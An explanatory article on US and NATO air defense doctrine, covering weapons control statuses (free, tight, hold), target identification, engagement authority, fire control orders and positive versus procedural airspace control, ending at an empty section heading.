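# Weapons Free, Weapons Tight and Weapons Hold in Air and Missile Defense

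## What do weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold mean?

Weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold are the three settings of a weapons control status, a standing order on how sure American air and missile defense units must be of a target's identity before they fire. The order also applies to fighter pilots. A commander declares a status for a particular area and time. Under weapons free, a crew may shoot at any target not positively identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, the normal status, it may shoot only at targets identified as hostile. Under weapons hold, it may shoot only in self-defense or when ordered to by proper higher authority.

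Commanders need such an order because air defense crews can see so little. The crew of a long-range missile battery sees an aircraft only as a track, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a doctrine manual for all the American services, defines as a series of related contacts on a display. A track has a position, a height, a speed and a course. Somebody has to work out, often in very little time, whether it is an enemy bomber or a friendly aircraft on the way home.

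A crew can mistakenly kill a friend or let an attacker through, and guarding against one mistake tends to make the other more likely. By setting a weapons control status, the commander decides beforehand which mistake the crew should risk when it is in doubt. The Joint Chiefs describe a raid in which many enemy aircraft and cruise missiles arrive at once, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction. A commander facing that raid may have to accept weaker evidence of hostility, and more risk of friendly fire, to keep a single aircraft or missile (a "leaker") from reaching its target. The U.S. Army (2020), in its field manual on air and missile defense, treats ambiguous air pictures and congested airspace as ordinary conditions, and describes the risk of fratricide (killing one's own or allied forces by mistake) as "ever present".

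### How a track gets an identity

Identification labels an object as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The best-known tool for this is identification friend or foe (IFF). Equipment on the ground or in another aircraft transmits a coded electronic challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder transmits the right reply.

A valid IFF reply is good grounds for calling a track friendly, but the lack of a reply proves much less, because neither an enemy nor a friend with a failed transponder will answer. The Joint Chiefs want every airspace plan to include procedures for recovering aircraft that cannot identify themselves, and they note that many small friendly drones carry no IFF at all.

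Other methods can also identify an aircraft. An observer may recognize it by eye, or a controller may match a radar contact to a position that the pilot reports over a secure radio. Some sensors can recognize an aircraft without its cooperation. Doctrine groups all these methods under positive identification, meaning identification from observed characteristics of the target. Knowing the type of aircraft may not show whether it is friendly, because, as the U.S. Army points out, friendly and enemy countries sometimes fly the same type.

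When crews cannot positively identify a track, they judge it by its behavior. Planners assign routes, altitudes, headings and times to friendly aircraft. The crew assumes that a track is friendly while it keeps to those rules, and may assume that it is hostile if it breaks them and nothing else identifies it. The Joint Chiefs call this procedural identification and accept that it brings a higher risk of error. For example, a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder that strays out of its assigned corridor looks the same to the crew as an intruder.

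A crew or its headquarters decides whether to label a track hostile by applying published conditions called hostile criteria. In the U.S. Army's examples, airplanes and helicopters may qualify if they begin to attack a defended asset, appear to be in an attack posture, or are not giving an appropriate friendly code. Drones may qualify if they are watching a friendly force. Ballistic missiles and large rockets generally count as hostile from the start, and the Army wants the criteria for ballistic missiles to be based on trajectory because their flight paths are distinctive. An attack in progress is much stronger evidence than a missing code, which may only be the result of a wiring fault.

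The rules of engagement are the directives on when and within what limits forces may fight. They include hostile criteria, the weapons control status and the right of self-defense, which overrides the rest. During an air or missile attack, the Army expects commanders at every level to take whatever action is necessary to protect their forces, and no weapons control procedure removes their right to do so.

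The limits of self-defense are less clear. The Joint Chiefs allow a unit to respond to a hostile act or to demonstrated hostile intent, which they define as the threat of imminent use of force, so a crew need not wait to be attacked. They also include the defense of other American forces nearby. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper without the authority of doctrine, is more cautious. It says self-defense "may or may not extend to defense of others" and that crews should normally find the answer in the special instructions for the operation. Those instructions may therefore determine whether a crew under weapons hold can fire at an attacker heading for a neighboring unit.

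### The three definitions

In the joint definition that the U.S. Army reprints, a weapons control status is a control measure that sets the conditions under which fighters and surface air defense weapons may engage threats in a particular area and time. It is based on the rules of engagement. The area air defense commander, who plans and runs air defense for a whole theater, declares the status or delegates that power to a subordinate.

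The Army's manual gives the three statuses from the most restrictive to the least:

- Weapons hold: a unit may fire only to defend itself or when "proper higher authority" orders it to.
- Weapons tight: a unit may fire only at targets "identified as hostile" under the rules of engagement in force.
- Weapons free: a unit may engage any target "not positively identified as friendly" under those rules.

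These definitions date from December 2020, and both parent documents have newer editions. The joint manual's new edition came out in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. A bookseller's listing dates the new edition of the U.S. Army (2025) manual to August 2025.

All three statuses define what a unit may do, so weapons free permits a crew to fire but does not order it to. A crew under weapons free can leave an unidentified track alone if it judges the track harmless. To order a unit to shoot at a particular target, a commander issues a separate fire control order, which can be given under any of the three statuses.

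The wording varies a little between communities. Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* calls the term a NATO brevity code, a standard word for radio use, and a "weapon control order" rather than a status. Its phrase for targets, "confirmed as hostile", sounds stricter than the Army's "identified as hostile". Naval and aircrew codes sometimes use "weapons safe" instead of "weapons hold". Infantry leaders use the same three terms for rifles and machine guns, where the target is a person or a vehicle and the soldier usually has no IFF to consult.

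A theater can have several statuses in force at once, because a commander may attach one to a weapon system, a volume of airspace or a type of aircraft. For example, a commander might keep all units at weapons tight against airplanes, hold one newly arrived battery at weapons hold until its communications work, and declare weapons free against drones below a certain height around a fuel depot. A gunner beside the depot then has to know what is approaching and where it is to tell which status applies, and that can be hard. The Joint Chiefs warn that crews who aim by eye often cannot easily tell where an airspace boundary runs, and they recommend routing friendly aircraft out of range of such crews where possible.

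A weapons free zone is an air defense zone that protects a key asset or facility. Inside it, crews may fire at any target they have not positively recognized as friendly. The joint definition excludes air bases, presumably because friendly aircraft fly in and out of them so often.

Including fighters in the definition also matters because in what doctrine calls a joint engagement zone, missile units and fighters engage threats in the same airspace at the same time. If the batteries were under a strict order and the fighters under a loose one, friendly aircraft would be only partly protected.

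### Four tracks under three statuses

To illustrate the differences, the table shows whether the crew may fire on each of four tracks. The first sends a valid friendly IFF reply. The second sends no reply and has done nothing hostile. The third meets the hostile criteria in force but is not attacking the unit watching it. The fourth is attacking that unit.

| Track | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
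|---|---|---|---|
| Valid friendly IFF reply | No | No | No |
| No reply, no hostile act | Yes | No, unless a missing reply is itself a hostile criterion | Only if higher authority orders it |
| Hostile criteria met, not attacking the unit | Yes | Yes | Only if higher authority orders it |
| Attacking the unit | Yes | Yes | Yes, in self-defense |

Under all three statuses, a crew may not fire at a track it has positively identified as friendly, and it may always defend itself. Of the four tracks in the table, weapons free and weapons tight differ only on the silent one that has done nothing. Switching between them therefore affects aircraft that nobody has identified as either friendly or hostile. Most of those are unidentified, but read literally, the definitions also include aircraft identified as neutral. Weapons hold differs from weapons tight on the hostile track. The crew may still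 fire at it, but someone higher up has to make the decision.

The exception in the second row can remove the protection that weapons tight gives friendly aircraft. Suppose forty friendly aircraft cross a sector, and two have failed transponders and no other way to identify themselves. Under weapons free, those two are legitimate targets. Under weapons tight, they are safe if the hostile criteria require threatening behavior. But if the criteria treat the lack of a friendly code as sufficient, as one of the Army's own examples does, they are targets again. An officer who wants to know how safe friendly aircraft are under weapons tight therefore has to read both the status and the criteria.

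Loosening or tightening the criteria also changes the risk of failing to engage an enemy aircraft. Strict criteria help an enemy pilot who stays silent and flies an innocent-looking course, because the crew has to wait until the aircraft does something hostile, and by then it may be close.

A smaller difference between the definitions concerns the word "positively." Under weapons free, only a track *positively* identified as friendly is off limits, while under weapons tight a target need only be identified as hostile. Taken literally, weapons tight could let a crew fire on the basis of a procedural identification, that is, because the track left its corridor and nothing else indicated that it was friendly. Weapons free, taken literally, would not protect a silent aircraft that had followed every routing rule, because its only claim to be friendly is procedural. Both definitions are subject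 to the current rules of engagement, which can and should close these gaps, but a crew could not learn this from the one-line definitions alone.

For the same reason, a track's label matters as much as the weapons control status. The Joint Chiefs describe an identification matrix, a logic tree that operators use to sort each track, which they then follow for as long as it stays in the area. If a track is not identified as friendly, they may assess it further against its position, the rules of engagement and the weapons control status. Labels can change during this process, and under weapons tight a change from unknown to hostile permits the crew to fire. A friendly aircraft mislabeled as hostile falls in the third row of the table, where weapons tight gives it no protection. Weapons hold would still give it some, because a second person has to agree before anyone fires, unless the crew believes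 that it is itself under attack, a judgment that depends on the same imperfect display.

Neutral aircraft fit these categories badly. An airliner is not hostile, so weapons tight protects it once the crew has identified it. But it is not friendly either, so the definition of weapons free alone would let a crew fire at it even after correctly identifying it as neutral. Other rules are meant to prevent this. The Army requires commanders to ensure that their soldiers follow the law of war as well as the rules of engagement, and the Joint Chiefs tell planners to make the air defense plan, the airspace plan and the rules of engagement agree about aircraft in international air corridors. Civilian aircraft, including those an adversary operates, may use those corridors until the proper authority closes the route and issues a notice to pilots.

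## Who sets the status, and what other orders govern fire?

The area air defense commander gets the power to declare a weapons control status, or to let a subordinate declare it, from the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation. The joint force commander appoints the area air defense commander and approves the rules of engagement for the theater. The Joint Chiefs of Staff normally want the post to go to the commander with the most air and missile defense forces and the communications to direct them during a battle. That is usually the officer who already runs the joint air operations, and the same officer typically controls the airspace. As a result, one person usually decides both how freely batteries may shoot and which routes friendly aircraft fly.

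### From the theater to the battery

The area air defense commander writes an area air defense plan, which the joint force commander approves. The plan contains detailed weapons control procedures for all the force's air defense weapons. A status may appear in this plan or in the airspace control order, which puts the separate airspace plan into effect. The U.S. Army notes that such documents may also name the officers who can identify tracks and authorize engagements.

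In a large theater, the area air defense commander may create regions and divide them into sectors if the joint force commander agrees. Each region and sector has its own air defense commander, who makes the decisions the area air defense commander has delegated, which can include declaring a status. An aircraft that crosses a boundary may therefore come under a different status. The Joint Chiefs worry about coasts in particular, where one commander may be aboard a ship and the neighboring one ashore, and want the two closely linked to prevent gaps.

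The Army runs no regions or sectors. The Air Force can run one from a control and reporting center, a ground station whose controllers watch the air picture and direct fighters. The Marine Corps has a similar center, and the Navy can use a cruiser, a destroyer or an aircraft carrier. The Joint Chiefs say only that the Army's role does not require the ability to run a region or sector. One likely reason is that a sector commander has to direct fighters as well as missiles, and the Army has no fighters. An Army battery therefore normally gets its status from an officer of another service, through its own battalion headquarters.

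### Why the Army commands a battery but does not control its fires

Army officers always command Army air defense units and cannot delegate that command. According to the U.S. Army's *Air Defense Artillery Brigade Techniques* (2016), an air defense brigade commands, equips, trains and deploys its forces. The Army also remains responsible for discipline and supply.

The area air defense commander controls fires. The Army's stated reason is that the fires occur in the airspace. Every service uses that airspace, so a battery that fires at a track could hit a Navy jet, or a fighter that the sector has just sent after the same target. The battery's own radar may not reveal the mistake in time. The area air defense commander has the airspace plan and a picture combined from many sensors, so the commander has a better chance of catching it.

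The Army gives the area air defense commander this control through a limited power called tactical control. It lets a commander direct how a unit uses its weapons on a particular mission, but not discipline, supply or reorganize the unit. In the Joint Chiefs' slightly different account, aircraft normally come under tactical control, while ground-based missile units work in "direct support" under mission-type orders, which state the goal and leave most of the method to the unit. The difference could matter in an argument about where a battery should move, but it matters little for firing, because the battery follows the area air defense commander's rules under either arrangement.

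An Army commander may therefore have orders to protect a port and still need someone else's authority to fire at the aircraft attacking it. The Army concedes that this "can appear problematic" and answers with the principle of unity of effort, under which everyone works toward the joint force commander's objectives. It also relies on its air defense artillery fire control officers to get firing decisions to batteries in time.

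A fire control officer works alongside the commander who holds engagement authority, usually in another service's operations center. The Joint Chiefs call this officer the single point of contact between Army fire direction centers, which manage the batteries' engagements, and the joint authority that controls them. The officer passes firing orders down and monitors what each Army unit is tracking and engaging. The officer also advises the commander on what Army units can do and what they will do if they lose contact, but the commander keeps the authority to engage.

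Fire control officers work at two levels. An officer from the Army's theater air defense command sits in the joint air operations center and coordinates shots at ballistic missiles outside the atmosphere, where the Army's THAAD system and the Navy's Aegis ships may both be able to fire. Officers from air defense brigades sit in the regional and sector centers. They handle aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles in their last phase of flight, and they connect those centers with the Patriot battalions. The Joint Chiefs want each brigade officer to have a dedicated position with voice links and a display of the air picture, "to ensure error-free clearing of fires".

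The Army also has some influence over the status, because the general who commands its air defenses in the theater normally serves as a deputy to the area air defense commander and advises on rules of engagement and weapons control measures.

Commanders in the chain may have less authority over allied batteries, because allied governments decide how much to hand over. If an ally's identification or communications equipment does not match American equipment, the Joint Chiefs suggest extra control measures or limiting that ally's units to self-defense. Limiting a battery to self-defense is stricter than weapons hold, because no higher authority can order it to fire at anything else.

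### Where the status sits among the rules

The Army sorts its air defense rules of engagement into six categories, and the weapons control status is one of them:

- The right of self-defense overrides the other five.
- Identification criteria, which include the hostile criteria, govern how a track gets its label.
- Fire control orders tell a unit what to do about one particular target.
- The weapons control status defines which tracks a unit may engage in general.
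- Levels of control define which commander may authorize an engagement.
- Modes of control define whether a unit has to ask that commander before it fires.

The Army describes the status as both part of the rules of engagement and based on them. Both can be true because the theater's rules set the outer limits and a commander chooses a status within them.

The authority to identify a track is separate from the authority to engage it. Identification authority is the power to assign an identity to an unknown contact, and the highest headquarters able to manage the battle normally keeps it, though short-range units usually receive both powers. A long-range battery under weapons tight might therefore be allowed to engage hostile tracks but not to declare a track hostile. It would have to wait for the label, so the officer who assigns labels would control its fire almost as closely as one who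 approved each shot.

The separation can also shrink inside a headquarters, where the Army allows one crew position to handle both identification and fire control during light or moderate combat. One person may then decide what a track is and whether to engage it, with no colleague there to question the identification.

### Who may authorize an engagement

A level of control is the echelon whose commander may authorize an engagement. The possible levels run from the area air defense commander through the regional and sector commanders to an Army battalion, battery, platoon or team. A commander may set different levels for different targets, such as ballistic missiles, drones, airplanes and helicopters.

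Short-range units need engagement authority held at a low level because they have little time to act. An Avenger, a light vehicle armed with short-range missiles, may see a small drone only briefly, and a gun crew defending a base against rockets has even less time. The U.S. Army does not expect such crews to wait while a request goes up the chain of command. Under its 2022 manual on short-range air defense, engagement authority normally rests at theater level but may be delegated as low as a team leader.

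*Maneuver Short Range Air Defense in Brigade Combat Team Operations* (Rodriguez, 2025) describes an exercise at the National Training Center in California in which an air defense battery let the commanders of individual vehicles engage helicopters and the two smallest of the military's five classes of drone, as long as they reported every engagement. The headquarters of the brigade that the battery was supporting made the decision for airplanes and larger drones. Small drones normally fly below 3,500 feet, while many larger ones fly much higher, where they are more likely to share the sky with other services' aircraft.

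Rodriguez found that this plan left out the coordinating altitude, a height that planners use to separate different users of the airspace. A vehicle commander could have had clear authority to engage a type of target without knowing at what height to check with someone else first. Rodriguez also wants divisions to have a procedure for threat aircraft that their units can identify but may not engage under the rules of engagement or the weapons control status.

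In the U.S. Air Force, an air base commander with the right delegated authorities may similarly run the close defense of the base, under the joint force commander and the area air defense commander.

### The three modes of control

In the centralized mode, a higher headquarters must authorize each engagement. In the decentralized mode, the higher headquarters monitors its units and intervenes only when it sees a reason to, which the Army calls management by exception. Autonomous operations begin when a unit has lost all communications with higher headquarters. People in the unit still make the decisions, so "autonomous" here does not mean that a machine chooses its own targets.

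Under centralized control, a battery needs permission from higher headquarters to fire, whatever its status, except in self-defense. It must ask even when it is at weapons free and the track is unidentified, or at weapons tight and everyone agrees the track is hostile. The status limits which targets qualify, and the headquarters decides which of those the battery will engage. A battery at weapons free under centralized control may therefore have less freedom to act than one at weapons tight under decentralized control, so a unit's status alone does not show how quickly it may shoot.

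Choosing between these two modes involves the same trade-off as choosing a status. The Army uses centralized control to reduce the chance of hitting friendly aircraft, and decentralized control to raise the chance of engaging an enemy as soon as it comes within range. The choice also depends on the equipment, since a headquarters must be able to see a battery's targets to approve them one by one.

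The Joint Chiefs describe decentralized control as the normal mode for ground-based air defense, but the Army says that Patriot units typically engage aircraft on orders from the engagement authority. The two accounts may differ because batteries have more freedom against ballistic missiles, which leave little time to consult the engagement authority and are hard to mistake for friendly aircraft. The Joint Chiefs also warn against confusing these modes with "centralized control with decentralized execution", a phrase air forces use for how they plan and fly missions.

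### Fire control orders

A headquarters can send a fire control order by voice or data link. Such orders are the means by which commanders exercise positive control, the subject of the next section. The Army lists five:

| Order | What the unit does | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Attacks the designated target | None yet |
| Hold fire | Stops firing at once, in an emergency | The crew must stop them from intercepting, if it can |
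| Cease fire (or cease engagement) | Stops the firing sequence against a target but may keep tracking it | Carry on to the target |
| Engage hold | Keeps the system from engaging a particular target automatically | Carry on to the target |
| Cover | Gets ready to engage a target and reports when it is tracking and ready | None at that target yet |

The difference between hold fire and cease fire is crucial once a missile is in flight. Headquarters mainly uses hold fire to protect a friendly or neutral aircraft, so the crew has to try to stop the missile. Cease fire normally keeps two units from shooting at the same target, so one of the missiles should keep going. If a controller learned that a target was friendly and sent "cease fire" by mistake, the missile would continue toward the aircraft.

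Three terms use the word "hold" with different meanings. Weapons hold is a standing status that may last for hours. Hold fire is an emergency order to stop. Engage hold applies only to Patriot and THAAD in automatic mode, when the system launches at a qualifying target unless the crew stops it. Crews mainly use engage hold to keep the system from engaging a target a second time while the first engagement is still under way.

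An engage order can be a command to attack or permission to do so. A higher authority can also use one to release a unit from weapons hold against a single target while the status stays in force for everything else. With a cover order, a headquarters can have a second battery ready in case the first one misses, or prepare a battery for a track that is not yet a serious threat. The Army's 2022 manual for short-range units lists only engage, hold fire and cease fire as primary orders.

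### Warning colors and alert states

People often confuse the weapons control status with two other settings, perhaps because all three tend to change when an attack is near. One is the air defense warning condition, a color for how likely an attack is. White means an attack by hostile aircraft or missiles is improbable, yellow means it is probable, and red means it is imminent or under way. The area air defense commander sets a baseline color for the whole force and may set different colors for aircraft and missiles. Subordinate commanders can raise the color in their own region or sector but cannot lower it.

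Army units also use local warning words for nearby threats. Under the Army's rules of thumb, "dynamite" means a threat is within 15 kilometers of the area where a division or brigade is operating, and "lookout" means one is within 30 kilometers. "Snowman" means that nothing is threatening the unit for now.

An alert state governs how ready a unit must be: how many people are at their stations, how the crew has set up the equipment, and what the radar may emit. The senior Army air defense commander sets it in coordination with the area air defense commander and the regional or sector commander. Alert states also give crews time for maintenance and training, because not every battery has to be ready to fire at all times. Short-range units rate readiness from 1, for crews in action or about to be, to 5, for crews that are resting, moving or repairing equipment.

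Neither setting determines what a crew may shoot at. Under a red warning and weapons hold, even a fully manned battery may fire only in self-defense or when ordered. To give the crew more freedom to fire, the commander has to change the weapons status, not the warning color.

### One hostile aircraft in three modes

Suppose a Patriot battery is guarding a port in a sector at weapons tight. Its radar picks up an aircraft that does not answer IFF. Controllers at the sector center, who hold identification authority, find no friendly flight on that route. The aircraft then dives toward the port. This meets the hostile criteria, so the controllers label the aircraft hostile, and weapons tight now allows an engagement.

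Under centralized control, the battery reports that it is tracking the aircraft and asks to engage. The request goes through the battalion to the fire control officer at the sector center, who takes it to the sector commander. If the commander agrees, the officer sends an engage order back the same way and the crew fires. The commander may instead send a fighter and tell the battery to cover the target. If no answer comes, the crew may not fire, even though the aircraft is hostile and the status allows the shot, unless its instructions count defending the port as self-defense.

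Under decentralized control, the battery does not have to request permission to fire. Suppose the sector commander has delegated engagement authority to the battery commander, who decides to fire as soon as the aircraft comes within range. The sector and the battalion follow the same track and intervene only if they see a problem. If another battery has already fired, they can order cease fire. If the pilot proves at the last moment that the aircraft is friendly, they can order hold fire. Their silence counts as consent, so they can prevent a mistake only if someone notices it in the seconds available.

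In autonomous operations the battery does not receive the sector's label, so the battery commander has to apply the hostile criteria to what the battery's own equipment shows and decide whether to fire. Nobody outside the battery can stop a mistaken shot. In this case the dive toward the port makes the decision fairly easy. It would be much harder if the aircraft were flying past in silence, because the battery commander could not ask the sector whether a friendly flight was due.

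### When communications fail

The Army tries to keep units from being isolated by giving each one a primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication, and it wants the backups to work independently of the primary. A battery becomes autonomous only when it has lost voice, data link and text chat. If it loses its data link but has a working radio, it can still ask for permission by voice, though more slowly and without a shared picture.

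Once a battery is fully cut off, its commander takes over responsibility for its fire. The battery still follows the existing rules of engagement, the status in force and any directives it has already received, so weapons tight, for example, stays in effect. A battery that had been under centralized control no longer has to ask for permission and can fire on its own commander's judgment at any target the status allows.

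Weapons hold restricts an isolated battery the most, because no one can reach it with an order to fire. While communications work, weapons hold and centralized control have much the same effect, since under both the crew waits for a decision from higher command. If the radios fail, weapons hold still keeps the crew from firing except in self-defense, but centralized control no longer restrains it.

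A commander declares a status for a particular time, so a unit that stays cut off may not learn that the status has changed elsewhere or expired. Friendly aircraft may also start using new routes. Only instructions issued before the unit is cut off can help with this, which is one reason the fire control officer has to know in advance how isolated Army units will act. The Army holds the unit commander responsible for "actions or inactions", so an isolated commander can also be held responsible for not firing. In March 2003 a Patriot battery that was largely cut off from its headquarters shot down a British Tornado jet.

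## How do positive and procedural control differ?

In air defense, positive control means control by live orders, and procedural control means control by rules issued beforehand. Both terms come from airspace management. A battery that loses all its links to headquarters stops receiving orders about particular targets, but it keeps the rules it already has.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Airspace Control* (2014) defines both types of control. Under positive control, the agency responsible for an airspace uses electronic means to identify, track and direct the aircraft in it. Procedural control relies on "previously agreed and promulgated orders and procedures". A controller exercising positive control can identify each aircraft on a display and tell its pilot to turn. Under procedural control, the pilot reads the day's order before takeoff and flies the published route, whether or not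 a controller is watching.

The U.S. Army's definition of positive control has "detection" where the joint definition has "direction". This is probably a mistake, but it leaves out an essential element, because a radar operator who can see an aircraft but cannot instruct its pilot does not have positive control of it.

The Army also applies the two terms to air defense fires. Fire control orders, such as engage and hold fire, are positive control because each concerns a particular target. The weapons control status, the warning colors, the rules of engagement and the published identification criteria are procedural control. They apply to any aircraft or missile that appears, so a status remains procedural even if a commander changes it by radio during a battle.

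Airspace control directs pilots, and fire control directs the crews who might shoot at them. A weapons control status can serve both purposes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list changing the status as one way to open a block of airspace for a set time. For example, a commander could make a block safer for helicopters by putting the batteries beneath it on weapons hold for an hour.

### Three meanings of "positive"

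The word "positive" means something different in each of three common phrases, and readers might take each phrase to mean more than it does.

| Phrase | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control of airspace | A controller can identify, follow and instruct an aircraft | Whether every battery nearby knows whose aircraft it is |
| Positive control of fires | A commander decides whether to engage one particular target | Whether the target's identification is sound |
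| Positive identification | Someone has identified an object from its own characteristics | Whether anyone may fire at it |

Positive control of fire, positive identification, and positive control of aircraft can each exist without the others. If a sector commander orders a battery to engage a track that controllers labeled hostile only because it left its corridor, control of the fire is positive but the identification is procedural. When an Avenger gunner recognizes an enemy helicopter by eye and fires under weapons tight, the identification is positive but control of the fire is procedural. A friendly pilot is in the most danger when talking to a controller while a battery below, which does not share the controller's air picture, sees only an unknown track.

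Positive control of fires also differs from the centralized mode, in which a battery must ask before every engagement. A headquarters that normally lets its batteries fire on their own judgment still uses positive control when it sends one a hold fire order.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) avoids part of the confusion by sorting identification methods differently. Identification is cooperative when an aircraft answers a challenge or reports its own identity over a secure data link, and non-cooperative when sensors recognize the aircraft's image, sound or electronic emissions. American doctrine puts both under positive identification. Both NATO and American doctrine use the term procedural identification for judging an aircraft by how it flies.

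### Identifying an aircraft by how it flies

The U.S. Army lists geography, altitude, heading, time and maneuver as the ways in which procedural identification separates one airspace user from another. A crew checks a track against each of them:

- **Geography:** The track is inside a published corridor or zone.
- **Altitude:** The track is at a height that planners have assigned to friendly aircraft. NATO planners can publish a "traverse level" above the low-level defenses, at which friendly aircraft cross them.
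- **Heading:** The track is flying in the expected direction. This is weaker evidence in the many NATO corridors that carry traffic both ways.
- **Time:** The corridor is open. A friendly aircraft that arrives an hour after it closes looks like an intruder.
- **Maneuver:** The pilot makes an agreed movement, such as a particular turn, to show that the aircraft is friendly.

Matching only the route, height, time or agreed turn is weak evidence that an aircraft is friendly, since an enemy pilot could enter a corridor by chance or follow a returning flight into it. An enemy is much less likely to match all four. The method also works only if planners already know about friendly flights, so NATO wants flight plans for friendly and civil aircraft coordinated beforehand.

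### Corridors and zones

Planners normally publish corridors, zones and their opening times every day in the airspace control order. American and NATO doctrine each contain dozens of such measures, and the table lists those that matter most to an air defense crew.

| Measure | What it is | What a crew can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Air corridor | A route set up to keep friendly forces from firing on friendly aircraft | A track that keeps to it is probably friendly |
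| Minimum-risk route | A temporary corridor for fast jets crossing the combat zone, planned around known threats | Low, fast tracks on it may be friendly jets |
| Safe lane (NATO) | A two-way lane between an air base and nearby corridors | Tracks in it are probably leaving or returning to base |
| Missile engagement zone | Airspace normally reserved for engagements by surface-to-air missiles | Missile crews, rather than fighters, normally take targets here |
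| Fighter engagement zone | Airspace where fighters normally take targets, usually beyond the reach of ground defenses | Friendly fighters are likely to be present |
| Base defense zone | Airspace around an air base, limited to the reach of its short-range defenses | Friendly aircraft may be landing or taking off |
| Restricted operations zone | Airspace set aside for one activity, such as refueling | An aircraft circling here may be a friendly tanker |
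| High-density airspace control zone | Airspace crowded with aircraft and weapons, often above a ground battle | The ground commander may have imposed a stricter weapons control status |

An engagement zone sets which kind of weapon normally engages targets there, but it does not by itself permit anyone to fire. The weapons control status still determines which targets qualify for engagement.

Navies sometimes add a crossover zone at the edge of the missile zone. Under NATO's rules, a fighter in hot pursuit may follow its target in, but the pilot has to count down the seconds remaining before the engagement.

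### Flying home past a missile battery

Suppose a friendly fighter is returning from a strike through a published corridor that is 10 kilometers wide, has a floor and a ceiling, and is open from 18:00 to 20:00. The corridor runs past a missile engagement zone, well within range of a Patriot battery at weapons tight. On the way out, the pilot switched off the fighter's IFF transponder at a line marked in the airspace control order, presumably to avoid giving away the fighter's position. The order marks another line where the pilot must switch it back on.

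If the IFF works, the battery challenges the fighter and receives a valid reply. The crew has then positively identified it as friendly and may not fire on it under any of the three statuses. The fighter's position in the corridor is a second reason to believe the reply, and NATO asks crews to check interrogation against at least one other source. Controllers may also be following the fighter and talking to the pilot.

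IFF may fail because the transponder is damaged, the pilot forgot to switch it on, or the equipment is incompatible. NATO now requires aircraft and other platforms entering a theater to have an IFF version called Mode 5, and treats the older Mode 4 as obsolete. But in formal reservations to the 2024 doctrine, Denmark reported that it had not yet fitted Mode 5 to all its air force and navy equipment, and the Netherlands reported that its work was unfinished.

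The silent fighter is still in the corridor at the expected height, heading and time, so the crew can identify it procedurally as friendly. That should protect it under weapons tight, unless a missing code alone counts as hostile. It would not be enough under weapons free, and the pilot would depend on the rules of engagement, or on a controller who recognized the flight and sent the battery a hold fire order. The plan's procedures for aircraft with IFF problems may also help, for example by having the pilot call a controller at a set point or make an identification maneuver.

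If the fighter also strays from the corridor, procedural identification starts to count against it. Perhaps the pilot is avoiding a storm, and the detour points the fighter toward the port that the battery is defending. To the crew, it is now a silent aircraft outside any friendly route and approaching a defended asset. Several things may still save it:

- Controllers who have tracked it without a break since they last knew its identity can keep the friendly label on it.
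- The pilot can report the fighter's position by secure radio.
- Under centralized control, the crew has to ask before firing, which gives someone else a chance to recognize the flight.
- Another friendly pilot may be close enough to identify it by eye.
- Strict hostile criteria may require an actual attack before the crew can label it hostile.

Most of these depend on live communications. If the battery is cut off, the fighter's main protection is the weapons control status and hostile criteria the battery already has.

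A fighter can also appear to stray while following its assigned route. If planners move the corridor 20 kilometers north at midday and the change reaches the pilot's squadron but not the battery, the pilot will fly as ordered, but the battery's crew will see a track outside the corridor they were given.

### What each method needs and how it fails

Positive control requires locating and identifying aircraft and communicating with them continuously. For this, the Joint Chiefs of Staff list radars, IFF interrogators, beacons, data links, radios and computers that process tracks. They consider this method the best protection against the risks of shared airspace, and the most expensive. Ideally they would put the whole area under positive control, but mountains may block the radar, equipment may be scarce, and some systems may not work together.

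An enemy has good reason to attack this equipment, physically or by jamming. Friendly aircraft that jam enemy air defenses may also degrade the sensors and radios their own controllers use, which makes aircraft harder to identify and increases the need for procedural control. NATO warns that in heavy traffic, controllers may be unable to exercise positive control over every airspace user at once, especially when the users include artillery and drones. It rules out positive control for cruise missiles in flight because they are too hard to track reliably, and relies on corridors and timing instead.

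Positive control of fires also takes time, which a fast or close target may not allow.

Procedural control is cheaper and less vulnerable to jamming, and it works well where there are few aircraft or no radar coverage. But everyone involved must have the current order, understand it and follow it. Planners can change the order several times a day during a ground offensive, and each change has to reach every squadron and battery it affects. The Joint Chiefs warn that classified information may force planners in a coalition to issue several versions of the airspace documents on different networks, which makes it more likely that two units will work from different rules.

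Published rules also work poorly in unexpected situations. A damaged aircraft may be unable to hold its assigned height, and a pilot diverted to another base may have no corridor to follow. American and NATO planners therefore want simple procedures. NATO warns that aircraft or fires may cause a friendly-fire incident if they cross one of these zones unplanned and unannounced.

Crews usually notice when positive control fails, because the display freezes or the radio goes silent, but they may not notice when procedural control fails. A crew with yesterday's order has a complete set of rules and no obvious reason to doubt them, so it may discover the mistake only after firing.

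### Why forces mix the two

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe airspace control as a continuum. Uncontrolled airspace takes few resources but carries the most risk. Standing corridors and zones reduce the risk but take more resources, and full positive control reduces it most and takes the most resources. The Joint Chiefs advise planners to start where efficient use of the airspace matters most and choose a suitable mix of controls there. Elsewhere, standing procedures are the minimum, and they remain as a backup if radars or links fail. Plans for positive control must include a way to switch to procedural control.

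NATO gives almost the same account. This is weak independent confirmation, because the 2024 edition adopted the American scheme for classifying airspace measures and some passages closely follow the American wording. The agreement does show that allied planners work from the same basic ideas.

NATO also describes an intermediate method, dynamic procedural control. A headquarters with a good picture of a particular area adjusts the published times and boundaries as the fighting develops. This lets more users share the airspace, but it needs many staff and good communications, and the headquarters may not be able to sustain it for long. The Joint Chiefs similarly allow controllers to issue procedural instructions in real time.

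The mix becomes harder to manage in a joint engagement zone, where fighters and missile batteries work in the same airspace. The Joint Chiefs say that under procedural control, every weapon system there must be able to distinguish enemy, neutral and friendly aircraft on its own. If the systems cannot, commanders should give fighters and missiles separate zones. NATO's navies normally separate them, and let them share airspace only when there is a reliable shared picture, reliable communications and well-practiced coordination. Even then, the navies stay ready to separate them again.

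### Patriot and Avenger

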